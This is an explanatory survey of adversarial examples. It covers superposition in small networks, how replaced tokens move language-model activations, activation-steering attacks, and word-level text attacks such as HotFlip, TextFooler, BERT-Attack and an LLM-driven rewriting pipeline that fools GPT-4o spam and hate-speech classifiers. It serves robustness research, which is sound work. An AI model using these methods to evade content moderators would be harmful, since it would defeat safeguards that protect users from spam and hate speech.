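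A layer with two dimensions and five classes is small enough to calculate by hand. In this example, the five class directions are 72 degrees apart around a circle, and the same directions are used to read out the logits. The dot product of neighbouring directions is 0.309, and that of any other pair is −0.809. The input contains evidence of 0.6 for class 0 and 0.4 for class 1, and an attacker adds 0.13 for class 2.

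| Class | Evidence before | Logit before | Evidence after | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.724 | 0.6 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.585 | 0.4 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.362 | 0.13 | −0.232 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.809 | 0 | −0.769 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.138 | 0 | −0.243 |

The answer changes from 0 to 1, although class 0 still has the most evidence and the attacker has not changed the evidence for class 0 or class 1. Direction 2 lies next to direction 1 and points largely away from direction 0, so evidence for class 2 raises the logit for class 1 and lowers the logit for class 0. With five dimensions, the directions could all be perpendicular, and each logit would equal the evidence for its class. Evidence for class 2 would then change the answer only once it exceeded 0.6, and the new answer, 2, would be correct.

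As in other two-layer linear networks, the best perturbation points in the direction W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). Here it changes the evidence for classes 0 to 4 in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 2 and 4, which is irrelevant to the choice between 0 and 1. If evidence can go below zero, this perturbation reaches the decision boundary with an ℓ2 norm of 0.074, about half the 0.141 needed when the directions are perpendicular.

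### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues gave their small linear networks a task like this one, in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. They could recompute the correct answer after every attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely followed the formula, and even those found by Square Attack, a search method that uses no gradients, reached a cosine similarity of 0.55 with it in the largest networks.

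When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. More compression made the networks easier to fool. With a two-dimensional layer, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. With a five-dimensional layer, it fell from 87.2% for ten classes to 33.5% for twenty. In another test, when one class's direction was kept perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

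Whether an attack transfers depends on how the second network arranges its features. In the five-class example, the attack still works if the second network's circle is rotated, because the dot products stay the same. But if the positions of classes 2 and 3 are swapped, adding 0.13 for class 2 lowers the logits of classes 0 and 1 equally, so the attack fails.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled how networks arranged their features by changing the training data. Features that are often active together tend to settle where they interfere least, so correlations in the data limit the possible arrangements. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. A pattern of correlations across all the classes produced nearly identical arrangements,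 and 98% of attacks transferred.

They then trained vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models, with a narrow layer just before the logits. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects on classes other than the original and target was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

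A network can also compress its features without a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, concentrated 95% of the variation in the activations in 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations are weaker evidence than the results from the small networks. Every logit is a weighted sum of the same few activations, so an attack that pushes the activations from "truck" towards "car" also changes the logits of other classes whose directions overlap with that push. With only two dimensions, such overlap is hard to avoid. The correlations therefore show which other logits an attack changes, but not why such a small change in the pixels was enough to mislead the network.

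Widening the layer also barely improved robustness. Under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 2 steps, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't simply a result of reduced capacity. The result also means overlap between the class directions can't be the main reason these transformers are easy to fool. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but the experiment didn't measure this. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, and expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

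### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, making a network robust should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. The networks came from Elhage and colleagues, who suggested the link in 2022. Such a network packs more features into the same space when each feature is active less often, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often features were active in the training data.

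Gorton and Lewis found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in a pair of networks they compared closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

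Nobody knows the true features of a large network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis found that, among ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, even if the features overlapped just as much.

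They also found that attacked images activated more features than ordinary images did. In the network's last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that strong attacks combine many interfering features, but an altered image could activate extra features for other reasons.

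Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the prediction on more networks and tasks, using a count of features instead of the reconstruction error. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Ten equally active features give F = 10, so in a layer of five neurons, superposition is 2. If one feature accounts for nearly all the activation, F is close to 1, even if the autoencoder finds many others. In small networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

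Adversarial training did not always reduce superposition. The number of effective features as much as doubled on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the last layers gained up to four times as many.

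These results rule out the simple prediction that networks become robust by reducing superposition. They are compatible with Gorton and Lewis's finding on ImageNet, because a ResNet-18 has to distinguish far more classes there and may have less spare capacity. Attacks may still exploit interference, since a robust network could store more features but arrange them so that the most harmful overlaps are small. Bereska and colleagues' count can't detect this because it measures how many features a layer uses, not the angles between them.

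The feature count also depends on the autoencoder's size and settings, so it is better for comparing networks than for finding the true number. Bereska and colleagues couldn't explain why moderate adversarial training sometimes added features while stronger training removed them. They changed the networks' robustness and then measured superposition, so they didn't test whether reducing superposition in a full-sized image classifier would make it harder to fool.

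## How a changed token moves a language model's activations

Language models, like image classifiers, seem to represent many features as directions in their activation space. Someone who can only edit text can move the activations only by replacing tokens. The model's layers determine the direction in which each replacement moves the activations, so the person can't choose that direction directly.

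### From one token to the answer

Most language models are transformers. A replaced token affects a transformer's answer in four steps:

1. The model looks up the new token's embedding, e′, instead of the old one, e. At this point the perturbation is e′ − e at one position and zero everywhere else.
2. Each position has a running sum of activations, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer adds two vectors to it, one from attention and one from a small network called an MLP. The MLP processes each position separately, so it can alter the change but can't move it to another word.
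3. Attention moves the change. For each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from that position and the earlier ones. If a later word puts 20% of its weight on the replaced token, and the weights stay the same, it picks up 20% of the change in that token's vector. The weights also depend on the activations, so a replacement can shift attention between other words too. Positions before the replaced token don't change.
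4. After the last layer, the model computes logits from the residual stream at the final position, h. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the logit of token i is w_i·h, where w_i is a vector that belongs to that token. If the replacement changes h by Δh, the margin of token i over token j changes by (w_i − w_j)·Δh.

Suppose the input is "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb. Overall, this film is", and the two most likely next tokens are "good" and "bad". The logits in this table are made up for illustration.

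| Replacement | Logit of "good" | Logit of "bad" | Margin of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 13.7 | 0.5 |
| "plot" → "story" | 14.3 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| "thin" → "slight" | 13.8 | 14.0 | −0.2 |
| "superb" → "dreadful" | 11.5 | 15.9 | −4.4 |

Replacing "thin" with "slight" hardly changes the meaning but reverses the answer, so the result is an adversarial example. The replacement lowers the margin by only 0.7, which is enough because the two answers were nearly tied. The same reduction would not change the answer for a glowing review with a margin of 5. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" has a much larger effect, but the result is not an adversarial example because a person would change their answer too. A classifier that outputs "positive" or "negative" works the same way, with two labels instead of two tokens.

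### Tracing sentiment through real models

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced how sentiment information moves through GPT-2 small, using short reviews that ended with "Conclusion: This movie is". Nine attention heads, which are separate attention operations within the layers, were responsible for most of this movement. Some copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the later word "movie", and others carried it from all three words to the end of the text. Changing the adjective can therefore affect the model's answer through "movie", a word that has no sentiment of its own.

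A single direction in the activations captured much of a text's sentiment. Tigges and colleagues tested this direction with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. They copied only the part along the sentiment direction, in one layer of Pythia-1.4B, between positive and negative texts. This reversed the model's preference on all of the template reviews and on 53.5% of phrases from real reviews. Copying the part along a random direction reversed it on none of the template reviews and 0.6% of the real phrases. In models trained to refuse some requests, altered inputs can likewise shift the internal signal behind refusal.

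The model's activations at punctuation also represented sentiment. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on real reviews by 76%, and removing it only at the commas reduced it by 36%.

The effect of a word also depends on the layer. Hatua (2025) reports in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* that the first four of GPT-2's twelve layers register whether a word is positive or negative at the word's own position, mostly regardless of context. Negation and sarcasm had their strongest effects in the last layer. But Hatua measured sentiment with a classifier trained on the final layer's activations, which may make the late layers look more important than they are.

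### Why most replacements do nothing

Replacing a token doesn't change the model's answer if the top logit leads the others by a large enough margin. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) shows how much this margin matters for the smallest possible changes, which come from rounding. Processing a text together with 31 others, instead of alone, slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, this changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all of them among the 1,405 steps where the top logit led by less than 0.05.

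A model's answer can become erratic when two next tokens are very nearly tied. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, adjusted an input to Llama-3.1-8B until two next tokens had almost equal logits. They then moved the embedding across a fine grid, by at most 10⁻⁸ along each of two directions. Neighbouring grid points gave different answers about 16% of the time, and the answers formed hundreds of separate patches. These patches come from rounding errors at a scale far below any token replacement, though they look like the tiny pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined. When Islam and colleagues made much larger changes, of size 0.1, the effect again depended on the direction.

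Replacements also fail because little of Δh lies along w_i − w_j, the only direction that affects the margin between tokens i and j. As with images, a random change moves the margin much less than an aligned change of the same length, typically only 1/√4,096 = 1/64 as much with 4,096 numbers per position. The changes caused by real replacements aren't random, but most have no particular reason to line up with the direction for one pair of answers.

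An attacker can search for replacement tokens that disrupt a model more than random ones do. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared random replacements with ones chosen using the gradient, at the same positions in Wikipedia text. The gradient-chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. In GPT-2, they also disturbed the internal activations more. These replacements didn't have to preserve the meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how often a reader would miss the change.

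### Plateaus in the activations

Later layers can also suppress a change before it reaches the logits. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports experiments that turned the activation vector at an early layer towards various directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured the effect near the end of the network. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, small turns had almost no effect. The effect grew only when the turn was large enough to leave this "activation plateau".

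Some directions left the plateau sooner than others. The researchers built directions for concepts such as gender, sentiment and wealth from pairs of prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then tested mixtures of two such directions and fitted the threshold angle α with

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1,

where φ sets the mixture, and α₁ and α₂ are the thresholds for the two pure directions. If p = 2, the model treats a mixture no differently from a pure direction. A higher p means that mixtures need a larger turn. The typical value was about 2.3 for the concept directions and 2.0 for random ones.

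The difference was consistent across models but small. Under the formula, sin α for an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times its value for a pure direction, which is only about 5% larger when p = 2.3. The true effect may be larger, because the concept directions are only estimates of the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the model is correcting interference from superposition, but they accept that plateaus could have another cause. They changed activations rather than tokens, so the results don't show what share of token replacements stay on a plateau.

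*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar pattern. Gradually moving the activations from those of one prompt to those of another barely changed the output at first. The path then typically crossed a single boundary between stable regions, where a small step changed the output a lot. Untrained models had no stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and larger models.

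This is quite different from the nearly straight lines that Goodfellow and colleagues found when they plotted an image classifier's logits. On a plateau, the gradient at the original token may be a poor guide to the effect of switching to another token.

### Where changes grow in larger models

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared activations for clean text and the same text with ordinary typing errors in five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the difference was large in the early layers, and later layers removed between a fifth and three fifths of it. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference usually started small and grew towards the output.

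This late growth was stronger in larger models of the same family. In the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average difference in the deepest third of the layers was 1.59 times that in the shallowest third. The ratio was 2.90 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.10 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

More change in the activations didn't mean more wrong answers, though. With three new kinds of typing error, Llama-3-8B's final activations changed about five times as much as Phi-3.5's. Yet Llama-3-8B kept 87–90% of its correct answers to school maths problems, while Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%. This would make sense if most of the change in Llama-3-8B was in directions that didn't affect the answer.

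Labiosa and colleagues also copied clean activations into the altered run, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-14B, this corrected about 73% of the failed answers when the layer was in the first third of the model, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last. Copying in random activations corrected about 20%, so not all of the recovery came from the clean text. Copying may work less well in late layers because attention has already spread the change. In Phi-3.5, however, the activations for failed and successful answers only became clearly different in the deepest layers. The change that causes a mistake can therefore start long before the activations clearly show it.

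In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for the layer where the answer begins to change. They swapped names in maths problems or rewrote numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars", and converted each layer's activations into next-token probabilities. In Mistral-7B, the most probable token for the altered problem first differed from the original's at layer 9.1 on average when the final answer became wrong, and at layer 11.6 when it didn't. The gap between the two problems' probabilities was 1.7 times as large at layer 4 when the answer became wrong as when it didn't, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer.

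The layer measurements are more convincing than the failure rates in the same experiment. Han and colleagues report that Mistral-7B went from a right answer to a wrong one on 63.1% of the problems with rewritten numbers. But in tests by Labiosa and colleagues, a slightly newer version of Mistral-7B solved only 59.6% of unaltered problems from the same collection. Unless the selected problems were unusually easy, Mistral-7B would not have solved enough of them in their original form for 63.1% to change from right to wrong.

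### Tokens that matter more than they mean

The tokens that reverse an answer aren't always the ones a reader would consider important. *Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (2026) tested a model that predicts which exceptions a piece of code should raise, replacing up to 30 highly ranked tokens in each input until a correct prediction changed. When the ranking came from layer 6, this changed 19,190 of 19,805 predictions. The last token replaced was a line break in 81.86% of these cases and a token with a clear meaning in only 2.19%. Line breaks may collect information about the preceding code, as commas collect sentiment in reviews.

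The effect of a small change can also grow as the model writes. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes blocking the stored attention vectors of one seemingly unimportant word in a maths question given to Qwen-3.5-4B. In more than half of cases, the first difference in the reply was an ordinary word rather than a number, a name or a logical term. The final answer still changed in 23.0% of cases, including 13.5% where it went from wrong to right and 4.6% where it went from right to wrong. These figures cover only questions where the method found a suitable word, and a user could not make this change by editing the text.

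### What an attacker can control

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives an attacker log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits of control. Writing directly into an activation vector of 512 16-bit numbers gives 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many. Most users can't write into a model's activations, but vision-language models take in images as vectors, so an attacker can use an image to influence the activations continuously.

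Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output such control could determine. (Fort's text gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible vectors of this size, but by its own definition there are 2⁸¹⁹².) The models had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. For each test, Fort took a random string of tokens as the context and another as the target. A perturbation was added to the embeddings of the first a tokens, and up to 300 gradient steps adjusted it to make the model continue with the target. The longest target that the attack could produce with a 50% success rate followed

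t = κa,

where κ is the number of output tokens controlled by one input vector. Using only a fraction f of each vector's numbers, or making one perturbation work for n contexts with different targets, changed this to t = κfa/n.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per vector, κ | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
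| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

For Pythia-70M, 24.2 output tokens amount to about 378 bits, and dividing 8,192 by 378 gives the 21.7 in the table. Placing up to 100 random tokens between the altered vector and the target didn't weaken the attack. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight tokens.

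Replacing real tokens was far less powerful. Fort went through the start of a 40-token context one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. In Pythia-70M, forcing one chosen output token took about 12 replacements, two took about 17, and four took about 33. Fort estimated that forcing each output token requires replacing about eight input tokens on average.

### Does a mismatch in dimensions explain the vulnerability?

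Fort proposes that adversarial examples exist because attackers control many more dimensions than the output has. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers but only ten possible labels, so regions belonging to every class can lie next to each other around an ordinary image. If there are far more possible outputs than the attacker's dimensions can reach, most of them can't be near any given input.

If this is right, a bit of input should control about as much output whether it comes from a token or an activation. The token attack needed 8.3 input bits per output bit, and the activation attack needed 21.7, or 2.6 times as many. Fort considers this a close match because one activation vector controlled about 200 times as many output tokens as one replaced token did.

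I think the comparison is only weak support. The figure of 21.7 is based on the assumption that all 16 bits of every number are useful to the attacker. If only about six were, the two attacks would match exactly, so the result depends heavily on that assumption. The token search was also greedy, and a better one might need fewer replacements, which would widen the gap. Finally, the comparison covers only one small model.

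The number of tokens one vector controls depends on more than its number of dimensions. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 are the same size and have vectors of the same length, but one vector controls nearly twice as many tokens in Phi-1.5. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ.

A more basic problem is that counting bits puts a limit on how many different outputs an attacker can choose between, but doesn't measure how close the nearest wrong answer is. Fort didn't limit the size of the perturbations or require them to go unnoticed. The contexts and targets were random tokens, so there was also no sensible original answer that a person would still consider correct. Fort mentions that using natural text made little difference in early trials, but gives no figures. The study is therefore good evidence that changing activations gives an attacker great control, but it doesn't show that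 small changes to ordinary text have the same effect.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found similar control in a larger model. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, they trained one input vector to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a text. The vector could encode up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words. It consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. For random words, it supplied about 4,541 bits that the model couldn't predict by itself, or one output bit for about every 14 input bits. This is close to the lower end of Fort's range for Pythia.

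But Kuratov and colleagues could store about twice as many bits of random text in a Llama-3.2-1B vector as in a Pythia-1.4B vector of the same length. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut trained models down to their first few layers and found that capacity rose with depth as well as width. So how much one vector can control depends on both its length and the layers that process it.

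Tarasov and colleagues also found that the usual way of counting controlled tokens can be misleading. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens when given the correct preceding ones. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.1% by this measure but 0.4% when the model had to continue from its own output, because the errors were at the first two tokens. Requiring perfect reproduction at every length still gave an average of about 1,438 tokens.

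These vectors seem to steer the model rather than give it information it can use. Placing one before a multiple-choice question lowered accuracy even when the original text was also included. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities, but doing so in the late layers had little effect, even though the vector attracted the most attention there.

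## Replacing words and letters while keeping the meaning

An attacker who can only edit text has a finite number of replacements to choose from, but far too many combinations to try them all. A 20-word sentence with 50 synonyms for each word has 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴. Attackers therefore score single replacements, keep the best ones and build on those.

### Scoring replacements with the gradient

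Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. If token b replaces token a, the estimated rise in the loss is

(e_b − e_a)·∇J,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. This is the same approximation that the fast gradient sign method uses for images, except that the change must lead to a real token.

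Suppose a classifier correctly labels a review negative, and the attacker wants to replace "thin" in "The plot is thin". In this made-up example, each word's embedding has two numbers. The embedding of "thin" is (1, 1), and the gradient there is (2, −1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Change from "thin" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slight" | (1.4, 0.8) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| "sparse" | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

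HotFlip would choose "sparse", but the gradient describes the loss only near "thin", and "sparse" is far from it. If the loss curves so that the true change is the score minus the squared length of the step, "slight" raises the loss by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and "sparse" leaves it unchanged (2.5 − 2.5 = 0), so "slight" is the better choice. An image attack can avoid this error by taking smaller steps, but a text attack has to move all the way from one token to another.

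HotFlip is fast because it scores every possible single-letter change with one forward and one backward pass. A 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 characters allows 13,800 such changes, and testing each one separately would mean running the model that many times. HotFlip then applies the most promising changes, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping the ten best partly altered texts at each step so that one bad choice doesn't ruin the search.

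Ebrahimi and colleagues used an attack called HotFlip on a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when it had to give the wrong topic a confidence of at least 0.9. When a confidence of 0.5 was enough, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. The attack could only create strings that weren't in the vocabulary, so it couldn't turn one real word into another.

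These misspellings hardly affected readers. At least three crowd workers labelled each of 600 stories, half of them altered. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered stories. A misspelling such as "mooP" is obvious but easy to ignore.

Whole words were much harder to replace. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements in a collection of movie reviews, about 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right.

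### Searching with synonyms

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, became the standard word-level attack. It needs no gradient, only the model's answers and confidence scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the score of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop and leave out function words.
2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 synonyms, using word embeddings designed to place synonyms close together.
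3. Discard synonyms with a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining synonym into the text. Discard it if a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, gives the new text too low a similarity to the old one.
5. If any of the remaining synonyms changes the label, choose the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the correct label's score most and go on to the next word.

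Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking in the first step. BERT, a 2018 transformer that researchers often fine-tuned as a classifier, classified 86.0% of short movie reviews correctly. Using this ranking, TextFooler reduced that to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words. When it replaced the same share of randomly chosen words, accuracy was still 68.3%.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT instead of a synonym list to find replacement words. It ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them. It then gives BERT the full sentence and takes BERT's most likely predictions at the chosen position as candidates. The original word stays visible because, if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. BERT's predictions can include antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters them out with a dictionary. Unlike TextFooler, it uses the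 first candidate that changes the label instead of looking for the most similar one.

The table shows how both attacks affected fine-tuned BERT classifiers, with 1,000 test texts from each collection.

| Texts (average length) | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Words changed | After BERT-Attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news articles (885 words) | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
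| Yelp reviews (157) | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| IMDB movie reviews (215) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| AG's News (43) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 10.6% | 15.4% |

The altered texts transferred poorly between models. Two older kinds of network still correctly classified about 85% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. Transfer was stronger on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The other models' accuracy on the altered pairs fell to 55–58%.

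### Is the text still the same to a reader?

Accuracy below 15% matters only if the altered texts still mean the same thing. To check this, Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers per task judge 100 altered texts from each of two collections. The judges gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of the movie reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. They also rated the altered texts as highly similar to the originals. Jin and colleagues found some bad replacements, such as "testify the ransom money" in a sentence about a man showing the money.

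Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that asking about similarity is too lenient, because two sentences can look similar but mean different things. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below 4 ("agree"). In one review, "Great character interaction" had become "Gargantuan character interaction". For 50% of the texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. Judges who saw a mix of real and altered reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

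Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits on the attack. The new version required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and it rejected any replacement that added a grammatical error.

| Texts | Meaning preserved, before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
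| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short movie reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Judges now spotted the altered reviews only 58.8% of the time. On the short reviews, a more thorough search with a genetic algorithm made about 160 times as many queries but raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Most of TextFooler's success therefore came from loose limits on meaning. In one attack that still worked, changing "film" to "films" in a review advising readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

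*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger test, with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts of at most 50 words, labelled the sentiment of each, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. In later parts, they tried to pick out the replaced words and compared altered texts with their originals.

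| Texts | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE, another attack that uses BERT | 55.4% | 50.6% |

When participants knew how many words had changed, they identified 52.4% of the changed words. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such attacks wouldn't work where people read the text. Participants may have been more suspicious than they would be in ordinary life, because the questionnaire told them that a program had altered some of the texts. The researchers also chose examples evenly across the range of alteration, which went up to 40% of the words for most attacks, so heavily altered texts may have been overrepresented.

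Whether a changed text counts as an adversarial example depends on what has to stay the same. TextFooler's texts often sounded odd and lost part of their meaning, yet readers labelled their sentiment almost as accurately as that of the originals. If only the sentiment has to stay the same, most of these texts are still adversarial examples. BERT-Attack replaced fewer words, but its replacements more often changed how readers labelled the text, which can happen even when a new word fits the sentence well.

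People also find it hard to replace words without changing a text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants replaced words in movie reviews under strict rules. Only 58% of their texts that fooled the classifier kept the original sentiment, and the machine-made texts were about as natural and grammatical as theirs. The difficulty seems to lie in the task, which partly explains the algorithms' weak results but doesn't make their altered texts any more convincing.

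Morris and colleagues accept that an attacker doesn't always need to avoid suspicion. People who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not care, as long as they can read it. Spam and fake news have to persuade their readers, so awkward wording hurts the attacker more.

### Language models as classifiers, graders and moderators

Simple edits are much less effective against newer language models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. They used PromptAttack, which asks a language model to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text. It fooled the classifiers at most 1.15% of the time, and in most tests it never did.

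In their own attack, one language model explains why the target gave a message its label, a second turns the explanation into rewriting instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth checks that the meaning is similar. If the rewrite fails, the process repeats with feedback, up to eight times. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 47% to 52% of spam messages in two collections, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hate speech, at a cost of about 7 cents per text.

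These numbers are open to the same question as TextFooler's, because a hateful message can stop being hateful when a model rewrites it to seem less hateful. A language model also judged the similarity. Sultana and colleagues noticed that this Llama-based checker gave high similarity ratings even to short fragments of the original spam, which a simpler version of their attack often produced. The results are strong evidence that guided rewriting beats random edits, but the success rates probably overstate how often the meaning survived.

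Small changes to questions can also make a model's answer less faithful to the information it has. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), gpt-5-nano's accuracy fell from 98% to 80% or 72%, depending on the attack. Larger models were more accurate on ordinary questions, but they weren't consistently harder to attack. Replacing single tokens with synonyms produced questions that real users would be unlikely to ask. The strongest model in the experiment was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, so the results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

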